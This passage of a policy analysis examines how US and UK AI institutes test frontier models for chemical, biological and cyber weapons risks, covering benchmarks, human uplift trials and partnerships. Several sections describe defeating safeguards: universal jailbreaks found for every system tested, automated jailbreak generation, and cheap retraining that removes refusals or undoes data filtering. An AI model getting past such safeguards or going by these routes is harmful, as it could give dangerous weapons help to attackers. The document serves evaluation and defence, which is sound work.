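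The guidance had to cover five topics. One was how to measure capabilities relevant to developing chemical and biological weapons or automating cyber-attacks. Another was how to address "societal risks", such as harassment and the impersonation of individuals. The other three were preventing misuse, testing whether the preventive measures worked, and managing risk from before development through to release.

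In a separate part of section 3.3, the White House ordered classified evaluations of whether advanced models could create or worsen chemical and biological threats. The institute would help plan them, but the Department of Energy would provide the facilities for a pilot project, and the Department of Homeland Security would supply threat information and help interpret the results. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody mistook the tests for weapons development. The United States has renounced biological weapons by treaty, and a secret government project to test whether AI can help design them could look like a breach to other countries.

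Biological security was a large part of the memorandum even outside the institute's duties. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists work for other agencies on screening DNA orders, checking the experiments that automated laboratories run for remote customers, and setting standards for publishing biological models and data.

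### Why nuclear testing went to the Department of Energy

The White House gave nuclear and radiological testing to the Department of Energy, acting mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for America's nuclear warheads. The NNSA had to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests. It would then complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, testing the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after modifications that might make it more capable.

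The memorandum does not explain this choice, but its instructions suggest a reason. The NNSA's tests could use "restricted data", the legal term for secret information about nuclear weapons, which the Atomic Energy Act protects under separate rules. A team limited to unclassified questions would have to leave out much of what matters about building a bomb. The Department of Energy already had the secret information, the specialists and the secure buildings. Jill Hruby, the NNSA's head, said in the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) that the department was unique among federal agencies in combining scientific and national security missions.

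For cyber testing, the institute would lead the unclassified work, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, would develop the classified tests. The institute would also lead the unclassified part of chem-bio testing, but no single agency took charge of the classified part. Knowledge about chemical and biological weapons was spread across several departments, which is probably why the White House asked for a plan first.

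This division explains why the institute's subject was chem-bio and cyber, but never all of CBRN. A developer that wanted the government to check its model for all four kinds of weapon would have had to go to both the Department of Energy and the institute. The institute would still have learned the results, because every agency that ran or funded safety tests had to share its findings with the institute within 30 days. If a model seemed likely to do significant public harm, the institute would normally be the one to tell the developer.

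### How far the institute carried out its orders

Biden left office on 20 January 2025, 88 days after issuing the memorandum. Every deadline in the table fell after that date, so his administration could only start the work.

The institute's clearest progress was on guidance. It had issued a first draft on the misuse of dual-use models in July 2024, before the memorandum. It published a second on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president, and cited the memorandum's request as one reason. Werner (2024) reports in a later update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* that the second draft incorporated feedback from more than 70 experts.

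The second draft recommends seven objectives for developers:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage the risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access.
4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Reduce that risk before deployment.
6. Watch for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages the risk.

The guidance applies to marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Like British officials before it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute cautioned that a model may help with only some of the tasks an attack requires. It added that existing controls on dangerous materials might matter much more than the model.

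The institute added two appendices to its second draft, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse, according to the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Biden had named both subjects in his memorandum's instruction on measuring dangerous capabilities. The chem-bio appendix is 16 pages long, about the same length as the seven objectives. Outside comments on the first draft may have encouraged the institute to be more specific, but the close match with the memorandum is the best evidence that presidential direction changed what the institute wrote.

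The second draft gives less space to societal harms. It cites child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images of real people as examples of harm that was already happening, but has no appendix on either. These examples partly answer the request for guidance on harassment and impersonation. The draft also excludes accidental harm and smaller specialised models, so it does not cover the biological design tools in the institute's October request.

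The institute produced guidance on chemical and biological weapons before Biden's deadline, but only as a draft, and it does not appear to have issued a final version. It took comments until 15 March 2025, and Werner described the document as still an active draft that August, almost four months after the deadline.

Whether the American institute met the target of two tests is less clear. By the end of 2024, it and its British counterpart had published the results of joint pre-deployment tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Anthropic released its model two days before Biden issued the memorandum, so on a strict reading only the o1 test counts. But the institute was instructed to "pursue" testing, subject to the companies' cooperation, and it had done that.

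The classified work has left less of a public trace. Officials were to send the plan for chem-bio evaluations to the national security adviser, and the institute's annual report was for the president, so the lack of published versions is weak evidence that officials never wrote either document. Similarly, the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that they never ran the Department of Energy's pilot project.

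### What survived after January 2025

Donald Trump could have cancelled the memorandum on his first day, as Shaw (2025) observed that month in *The National Security Memo on AI*. He revoked Biden's 2023 executive order that day but left the memorandum in place. Soon afterwards he ordered senior officials to end Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI models, according to Klare (2026) in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. It was debatable whether this order covered the institute's testing, because the testing was voluntary and so did not regulate anyone.

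The memorandum formally remained in force for another 16 months. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) gives 5 June 2026 as the date Trump replaced it. By then, all the deadlines for the institute's first round of work had passed. The memorandum's survival does not prove that anyone was still following it, because an agency can neglect an old instruction that its new leaders have no interest in enforcing.

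The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. Trump addressed it to the heads of departments including Energy and Homeland Security, but not to the commerce secretary. Its public text gives the institute no duties and does not mention chemical or biological weapons. It drops the earlier instruction for the Department of Energy to lead testing of AI for nuclear risks. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so the public text may not contain all of his instructions.

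There is little sign that the administration objected to chem-bio testing. In its fact sheet, the White House complained that Biden's memorandum had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Opponents of the change also focused on issues other than chem-bio testing. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the privacy group EPIC criticised the loss of a framework that had protected civil rights and liberties when security agencies used AI.

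By June 2026 the institute's work had a separate basis in a list of tasks that the Commerce Department drew up when it renamed the institute in 2025. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who described that change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The wording on weapons testing supports him. Biden's memorandum listed "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate". The institute's current remit from NIST gives the first three as its examples, in the same order. Autonomy and the reference to civil rights are gone from the list.

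The institute therefore continued its chem-bio testing work after the presidential document that had assigned it was no longer in force, most recently with the DualChem question set. But the White House has shifted its attention towards cyber. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the testing framework the White House completed that August concerns models' ability to hack.

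Presidential influence over the institute has also become more direct. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that about six months earlier the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited two White House officials to help manage the institute: Michael Kratsios, who leads science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration also planned to move three senior institute officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Cairncross's involvement may strengthen the emphasis on cyber, though neither man's role gives him a reason to abandon the work on chemistry and biology.

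### How American reasons differed from British ones

The two governments agreed most closely about secret knowledge. British ministers argued that only a state could run evaluations on national security issues. The U.S. AI Safety Institute claimed more modestly that information about chemical and biological weapons may be "closely guarded" and that developers may lack the expertise to assess the risk. The American claim is easier to defend because it allows that some companies may hire good specialists.

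Both countries had to find a way for an open research body to use secrets. The British institute relied on its ties to other parts of the state. The White House instead divided the work by level of secrecy, giving the American institute the unclassified tests and other agencies most of the classified ones. This made the American institute's job easier to define, but it may also have limited what its tests could show, because a model could pass every unclassified test and still be dangerous if the most revealing questions about a weapon are secret.

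The British put more weight on independence from the companies, while American officials wrote more often about collaborating with them. The American institute described outside evaluators in its misuse guidance as a complement to the developers' own risk management.

American officials also had a competitive reason for testing. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that agencies would adopt AI faster if they trusted it, because uncertainty made them cautious. CSIS quotes him to explain why a memorandum meant to speed up the use of AI also contained so much about safety. His argument is a good reason to test whether AI systems are reliable, but a much weaker reason to test whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a nerve agent, since the army could use a model safely even if the public version were dangerous.

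The American documents mostly lack an argument for choosing chemical and biological weapons over other dangers. British officials published a discussion paper that weighed the evidence and admitted that experts disagreed. Biden's order and memorandum named the threats and assigned the work, as such documents usually do. The institute set out the reasons for doubt only later, in its guidance to developers.

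The president's instructions explain the institute's formal duties and why those duties did not include nuclear weapons. They explain its interest in biology less fully, because its staff were already asking scientists about biological design tools and working closely with a British institute that had put chem-bio and cyber first. The staff might well have chosen the same two subjects if Biden had left the decision to them.

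## Knowledge, uplift and safeguards: what the tests measure and have found

Testers cannot measure "help with a weapon" directly, so both institutes have had to break it into parts they can measure: how much a model knows about chemistry and biology, how much it helps a person do something, and how hard its safeguards are to defeat. Public discussion often confuses them. If a model outscores people with doctorates in biology on a test, the result shows how much the model knows, but not whether many more people could make a virus with its help.

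### What models know

The UK institute (AISI) released its first technical results in May 2024. Its testers had asked five models more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology, compared with 101 microbiology questions in the 2023 test. The institute later estimated that models first outperformed biologists with doctorates on its open-ended questions at the beginning of 2024.

The two institutes' joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed on 19 November and 18 December. Reports on a single named model have since become common in cyber testing. In 2026 AISI posted cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, but its index of posts lists no equivalent for chemistry and biology. The chem-bio results it publishes are mostly trends across unnamed models. Withholding the names may be prudent, since a ranking could show an attacker which model to choose,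 but outsiders then cannot use the results to compare products.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains the fullest set of results, drawn from two years of tests of more than 30 systems. For chemistry and biology, the testers wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. The questions covered experiment design, laboratory techniques, interpreting the output of scientific software, and general knowledge. Human experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. In 2022 models scored about 40% below the experts in biology, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% above them.

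Those percentages are relative to the experts' score, so a model that beats their 38% by 60% gets about 61% of the marks, not 98%. That is still a large lead, and models' scores had risen from about 23% in three years.

The experts may have scored only 38% because the questions ranged widely, and a biologist who has spent ten years on one kind of cell may know little about another. The comparison is probably between a model trained on text from across the field and people who were often answering questions outside their specialism. AISI also accepted professional experience in place of a doctorate, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy, and someone with that background might do poorly on questions about laboratory technique. The result is therefore good evidence that models have broader knowledge than individual experts, but weaker evidence that a model knows more about a particular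 pathogen than the person who studies it.

Other tests are closer to practical work, including a set of questions on troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested could do so. The best model scored a little over 80% on the biology questions. Language models marked the answers, and the institute says it is still working on how to check their marking.

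Another set of questions includes photographs, because a beginner with a cloudy dish may not know how to describe the problem. Models did much worse than experts on these questions until mid-2025, when some models outperformed experts for the first time.

AISI also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Graders scored each one out of ten, and a score below five meant the protocol lacked something essential. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024, and laboratory staff carried out some of them and confirmed that they worked. On a longer design task, models with search tools could find the genetic sequences they needed but struggled to put the whole design together.

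The main American result is more recent and covers only chemistry, the subject the government chose. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions and evaluators with doctorates reviewed each one. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and the handling of information. Scale AI tested more than 30 models on them. The average score was about 50%, and the best was about 67%. These scores can't be compared with the British 61% because the questions were different.

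Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject because it builds tests for governments. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could easily build them in any other field that officials cared about. The company kept the questions away from models so that none could learn the answers in training. This makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check.

### From knowledge to uplift

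Uplift is a comparison, so measuring it requires a control group that works without the model. Ideally, researchers assign people to the two groups at random, because if participants could choose, the most motivated might all pick the model.

In an AISI study, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, which means producing live virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

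The 4.7 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities, so it does not mean that success was almost five times as likely. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. If 20 people in 100 succeed with the internet alone, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175 with the model, which is a probability of 54%. In general, if *p* is the success rate with the internet alone and *R* is the odds ratio, the success rate with the model is *Rp* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*).

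The institute does not give the internet group's success rate beside the ratio, so the starting rates in this table are invented.

| Success with internet alone (invented) | Success with the model | How many times as likely | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.8% | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 54.0% | 2.7 | 34.0 |
| 50% | 82.5% | 1.6 | 32.5 |

"Almost five times as likely" is roughly right only when few people succeed without the model. If 20% succeeded without it, the phrase would imply that 94% succeeded with it, and if 50% did, it would imply an impossible 235%. The choice of measure also affects how alarming the result seems, because the row with the biggest multiple has by far the smallest gain in the number of people who succeed.

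The British result is still substantial. Even at the low end of the confidence interval, an odds ratio of 2.8 would raise a 20% success rate to 41%. The greater limitation is that someone still has to carry out the written protocol.

The institute also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. This does not establish uplift, because AISI gives no success rates for this work and no comparison with novices who had only the internet. Heavier use may not have caused the greater success either, since people who ask a model more questions may be more determined, and determined people tend to do better at laboratory work anyway.

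Transformer's headline, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, presents AI as the cause. That may be true, and the protocol study makes it more plausible, but the published laboratory finding doesn't prove it.

DualChem included a small amount of evidence on uplift in chemistry. People with bachelor's degrees in the subject scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without AI and about 48% with it, according to Sehwag. The gain can be described with equal accuracy as 16 percentage points, a 50% relative improvement, or a near doubling of the odds of a correct answer.

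The average model scored about 50% on the DualChem questions without human help. If the tasks were of similar difficulty, the participants added little to what a model could do alone. They may have mostly passed on its answers, or they may have rejected some good ones. The participants had studied chemistry for three or four years, so the result cannot show what a complete beginner would gain.

### The trial of 153 novices

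The best public evidence on hands-on work comes from outside both institutes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, though half had a background in biological subjects. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks.

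The researchers assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the summaries that search engines generate. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals should not have held the AI group back much. The trial's five tasks together modeled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. After the first task, participants could choose which to attempt, but they had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

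Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. That difference could easily be due to chance, and no individual task showed a statistically significant difference either. Growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap on this task was wider (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and statistically significant.

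Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in an unplanned statistical analysis, which estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Together these results suggest that AI gave a modest benefit, often helping people get further into a task but not finish it.

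The trial was too small to detect such a benefit reliably. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The work proved much harder than they expected, and at the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not show that AI made no difference.

This trial is consistent with the British protocol study, because a model could help a great deal with writing a plan and only a little with carrying it out. But the trial does limit how far the British figure can be applied to laboratory work. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, a 6.6% success rate would have risen to about 25%, and around 19 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The large gain in writing plans almost certainly did not carry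 over in full to the laboratory with the models of mid-2025.

The participants' opinions fit this reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the last, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The researchers also found no significant link between how heavily people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells. This seems inconsistent with what the British institute saw in its laboratory studies, though the tasks and participants may have differed enough to explain the difference.

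Researchers still disagree about why the models helped so little. One explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, a barrier British officials had already identified in 2023. Another is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested the second explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They did the analysis for SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, in partnership with RAND.

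The reanalysis examined one task in which participants had to choose the right starting materials before doing any hands-on work. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. But many had asked for several materials at once, and the notebooks showed that they often went on to use the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with the about 21% implied by the original figures.

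This reanalysis attributes some of the failures to the models' advice rather than to people's lab skills. It doesn't establish how many, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial with today's models would probably find more uplift if bad advice was a large part of the problem, but better models would help less if tacit knowledge was the main obstacle.

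SecureBio's scientists doubt that inexperience offers much protection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. However, about 93% of the same group failed to complete the core tasks, even though somebody else had bought the equipment and set up the laboratory.

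### How hard the safeguards are to defeat

Testers measure safeguards by attacking them. The UK institute's staff act as malicious users and look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a given model across a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested. The answers they obtained this way were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

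AISI compared the safeguards of two leading AI systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the later one's, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

The comparison involves only two systems, and the two attacks were of different kinds. In the ten-minute case the expert used a weakness that was already public, while the later system required a new attack. The earlier result therefore partly reflects how slowly a company had dealt with a known problem. An expert may also spend seven hours finding a new attack, but anyone who obtains it can then use it in minutes until the company fixes the fault.

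According to AISI, the improvement came after several companies added layers of protection. They changed how they trained models to handle harmful requests, added systems that monitor conversations in real time, and worked harder to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. The institute tests safeguards with developers, so it probably deserves some credit. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also states that developers use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards, but its examples are cyber tasks and the behaviour of agents, so it is only indirect evidence about chemistry and biology.

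Safeguards have improved unevenly. Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, and the institute's staff often found it much easier to get harmful answers on other subjects. Basic attacks that anyone could look up still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public attack competition, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work the company puts into them.

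The number of hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model may also become a less useful measure of its safety if software can find the jailbreaks instead. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Private testers now publish a different measure, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, covers attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons from 54 models. In November 2026, it put the chance of success on chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the chance was 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons.

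These are low rates for one attempt, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% failure rate would give about an even chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, though, and the rates measure only one layer of protection. A company that watches its accounts might ban the user long before the fiftieth attempt.

DualChem tested models on ambiguous questions, for which refusal is not always the right response. Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway, which Sehwag told FedScoop was the most surprising result. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' danger ratings for the questions also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

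Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may not be enough, and the results support this. The high rate of answers is not by itself a failure, since chemists need answers to such questions too. The more worrying result is that the models did not consistently refuse more often when the risk was higher.

### Protecting models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. With an open-weight model, a user can switch off the monitoring and cheaply train the model to stop refusing, and the developer cannot repair a fault in copies that people already have. AISI cited outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. Strong safeguards on the best closed models may therefore delay access to the knowledge, but it is likely to become available without them before long.

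One response is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data, the huge collection of material from which it first learns. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text on dual-use biology and found that models trained on the remaining data knew much less about the subject but were just as capable in general. Deliberate attempts to train the knowledge back in, using up to 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), did not close the gap.

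*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which the UK institute published in October 2026, is less encouraging about specialised tools. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and compared models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

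The filtering made the models noticeably worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, but left them nearly as good with other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. But further training on the missing material restored the lost performance, and the computing cost only about $80 even for the largest models.

The two studies used different models, data and tests, so they don't show that filtering generally works for text and fails for proteins. They do show that developers cannot assume a result from chatbots will hold for biological tools. This matters because AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason why it is safe to release a model's weights. The $80 cost would not stop anyone, so any remaining protection comes from the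 difficulty of getting the relevant data and knowing what to do with it.

Another response is managed access, in which developers keep a tool on their own computers or withhold some details of how they built it. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, favours a version of this. It argues that AI agents skilled at programming can defeat filtering by retraining a model to recover some of what the filter removed, and that developers of powerful biological tools should therefore verify who their users are.

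Programming agents could weaken managed access as well. A scientific paper often describes a tool in enough detail for a skilled team to build something similar, and an agent might do this for someone without that skill. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces ReproBAIT, a test of this ability that the institute built with SecureBio. Testers give an agent limited public information about a published tool and measure how well it can reproduce the tool.

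The better agents do on this test, the less protection identity checks on users provide when a developer also publishes its full method. Managed access would then have to cover the paper and the data too. That would do serious harm in a field where scientists rely on published methods to check one another's work.

### How far benchmarks are from a real attack

Many specialists doubt that any of these scores reveal much about the danger to the public, including Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a paper on what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

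CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues for measuring marginal risk, as the American guidance on misuse does. To do this, testers would have to specify the harmful outcome, the kind of attacker, the attacker's existing resources, and the obstacle that the model removes. They would then measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or required expertise.

A set of chemistry questions supplies almost none of this. The British protocol study supplies more, including a type of user, an obstacle and a comparison with the internet. Hong and colleagues' trial also included the physical work, but it left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it treated the tasks as separate exercises rather than one continuous project. None of these studies tested whether someone could avoid the police. The public evidence on uplift is also mostly about biology,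 so it is a poor guide to chemical weapons, which require different materials and skills.

Hong and colleagues suggest another reason benchmarks may overstate how much AI helps beginners. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter or what to ask next, and may not notice a wrong answer. In their trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can interpret photographs of experiments.

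Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. AISI found in 2026 that agents solved harder tasks when testers raised the usual limit on computing power. An attacker with more time and money than a tester might therefore get more from a model. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, because better tools and more practised users could increase the uplift.

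The difference between answering test questions and carrying out an attack is a good reason not to convert a benchmark score into a probability of disaster, but a weaker reason to abandon question sets. They were most useful when models did badly on them. A model that cannot answer basic questions about pathogens, even after testers have tried hard to improve its answers, is unlikely to guide anyone through a difficult procedure, so a low score could justify skipping the expensive tests.

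The tests have largely lost that use. Once every frontier model outperforms the experts at troubleshooting, another high score tells a government little about whether the next model is more dangerous than the last. Harder questions would separate the models again, but they would not show how much a model helps an attacker. Measuring that requires studies with people and probably some tests in classified settings.

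AI models change faster than researchers can finish studies with human participants. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks of the 2025 trial, and the researchers added both partway through. They published their results the following February, six months after the last session. By the time SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the transcripts that November, newer models no longer made several of the errors they found.

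## Partnerships with national laboratories and biodefence bodies

Private organisations can do much of the testing described so far. Active Site ran the trial of 153 novices, Scale AI built DualChem with the US institute, and AI companies check their own models for weapons risks. A government tester therefore needs to add something to this work, and most of what it can add comes from its partners. Defence laboratories and intelligence agencies can give it experts with security clearance, classified knowledge about threats, and secure places to work. AI companies can give it access to models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

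The government's advantage is that it can combine all four of these, though it has no monopoly on any of them. A company can test its own model without safeguards, a university can remove them from an open-weight model, and private contractors can employ people with clearances. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a terrorist group gave up on a toxin after failing repeatedly at one step. A government tester can ask an unguarded model about that step and show the answer to a chemist who knows why the group failed. The government can also repeat the test on several companies' models, which rivals would probably not let one another do.

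### Dstl and the British chem-bio team

The UK institute's main partner on weapons is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence. Dstl's scientists at Porton Down in Wiltshire study chemical and biological weapons to defend against them. They identified the Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018.

In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee about the institute's new name, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote that the institute's experts "collaborate closely" with Dstl to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI (Kyle, 2025). He did not say who writes the questions, whether Dstl's staff use the models themselves, or whether anyone checks a model's instructions in a laboratory.

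The AI Security Institute describes its cyber work more fully than its chem-bio work in its research agenda, but the two probably follow a similar pattern. Staff and security partners identify ways AI could contribute to serious harm. They define the capabilities a model would need in each case and try to establish how much expertise a person would need to get that help from it. They then build tasks of increasing difficulty, and specialists probe the model further by hand. The institute also develops ways to relate the results to the risk of real attacks.

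In chemistry and biology, Dstl's knowledge would matter most at the beginning and end of this process. Before anyone writes a test, its scientists can identify which obstacles actually stop attackers. Once the results are in, they can judge whether a high score means an attack has become easier. Machine-learning researchers and biologists without a background in weapons could do much of the work in between.

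The institute is also building its own team of security-cleared experts. In the summer of 2026 it advertised for a virologist to join a chem-bio team that already included virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and biosecurity experts. This is a big change from 2023, when the taskforce measured its progress by its researchers' years of experience with AI. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* lists experience at Dstl as an advantage. The team planned to greatly expand its testing over the following year and to work more closely with AI companies, the drug and biotechnology industries, and the security services.

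The institute's new virologist has to pass Developed Vetting, the British clearance for people who regularly handle top-secret material. This suggests that Dstl shares some of its secrets with the institute. Vetting typically requires about ten years' residence in the UK, which probably excludes some good candidates, because virologists often move between countries.

The institute is linked to the intelligence agencies through its staff as well as through formal partnerships. The New York Times reports that some of its roughly 100 employees came from those agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which brings together universities, government departments and intelligence agencies. LASR's purpose is to strengthen Britain's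 cyber resilience, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*. Of the institute's named security partners, only Dstl has a clear connection to chemical and biological weapons.

Outside contractors do some of the work that depends less on secret knowledge. The taskforce's early partners included Gryphon Scientific and Faculty AI, and the institute has since built its ReproBAIT test with SecureBio. In 2024 it signed a contract worth almost £500,000 with the technology firm Pattern Labs to study new attacks on frontier AI systems and ways to stop them. PublicTechnology reported that the institute wanted to simulate attacks in which people used generative AI to help create chemical weapons or disrupt democratic processes. Breaking a model's safeguards mainly takes computing skill, so the government can hire a firm to do it without telling the firm much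 about weapons.

### MI5's warning and its new centre

In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that he also said this had not yet happened. He worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors" might gain new capabilities if governments failed to put effective guardrails around AI.

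Reuters reported that MI5 had already caught potential attackers using AI for a more ordinary purpose, to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. McCallum's fear about biological weapons was a forecast, and the public cannot see the intelligence that may have informed it. But the forecast fits the test results better than a claim that AI has already made these weapons easy to obtain.

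McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which is based at MI5 and draws on the UK institute and other agencies, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The centre could fill a large gap in the testing. The institute's tests can show what a model would tell someone but not who wants a weapon or has tried to make one, and MI5's investigators look for those people.

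AI companies know what people ask their models, which neither organisation normally does. In September 2026 Anthropic flagged five instances between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people had used its Claude models for biological work with potential weapons applications. EconoTimes notes that the company did not claim these users intended harm. A company would struggle to establish intent from a conversation alone, but a security service can investigate the person. The state's secret knowledge is therefore more useful when companies also share what they know.

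### The TRAINS Taskforce

The American arrangement is more formal. On 20 November 2024, a month after Biden's National Security Memorandum, the US institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with itself as chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other initial members:

- the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI in the armed forces;
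- the Department of Energy, along with ten national laboratories;
- the cybersecurity agency CISA and the department it belongs to, Homeland Security;
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency.

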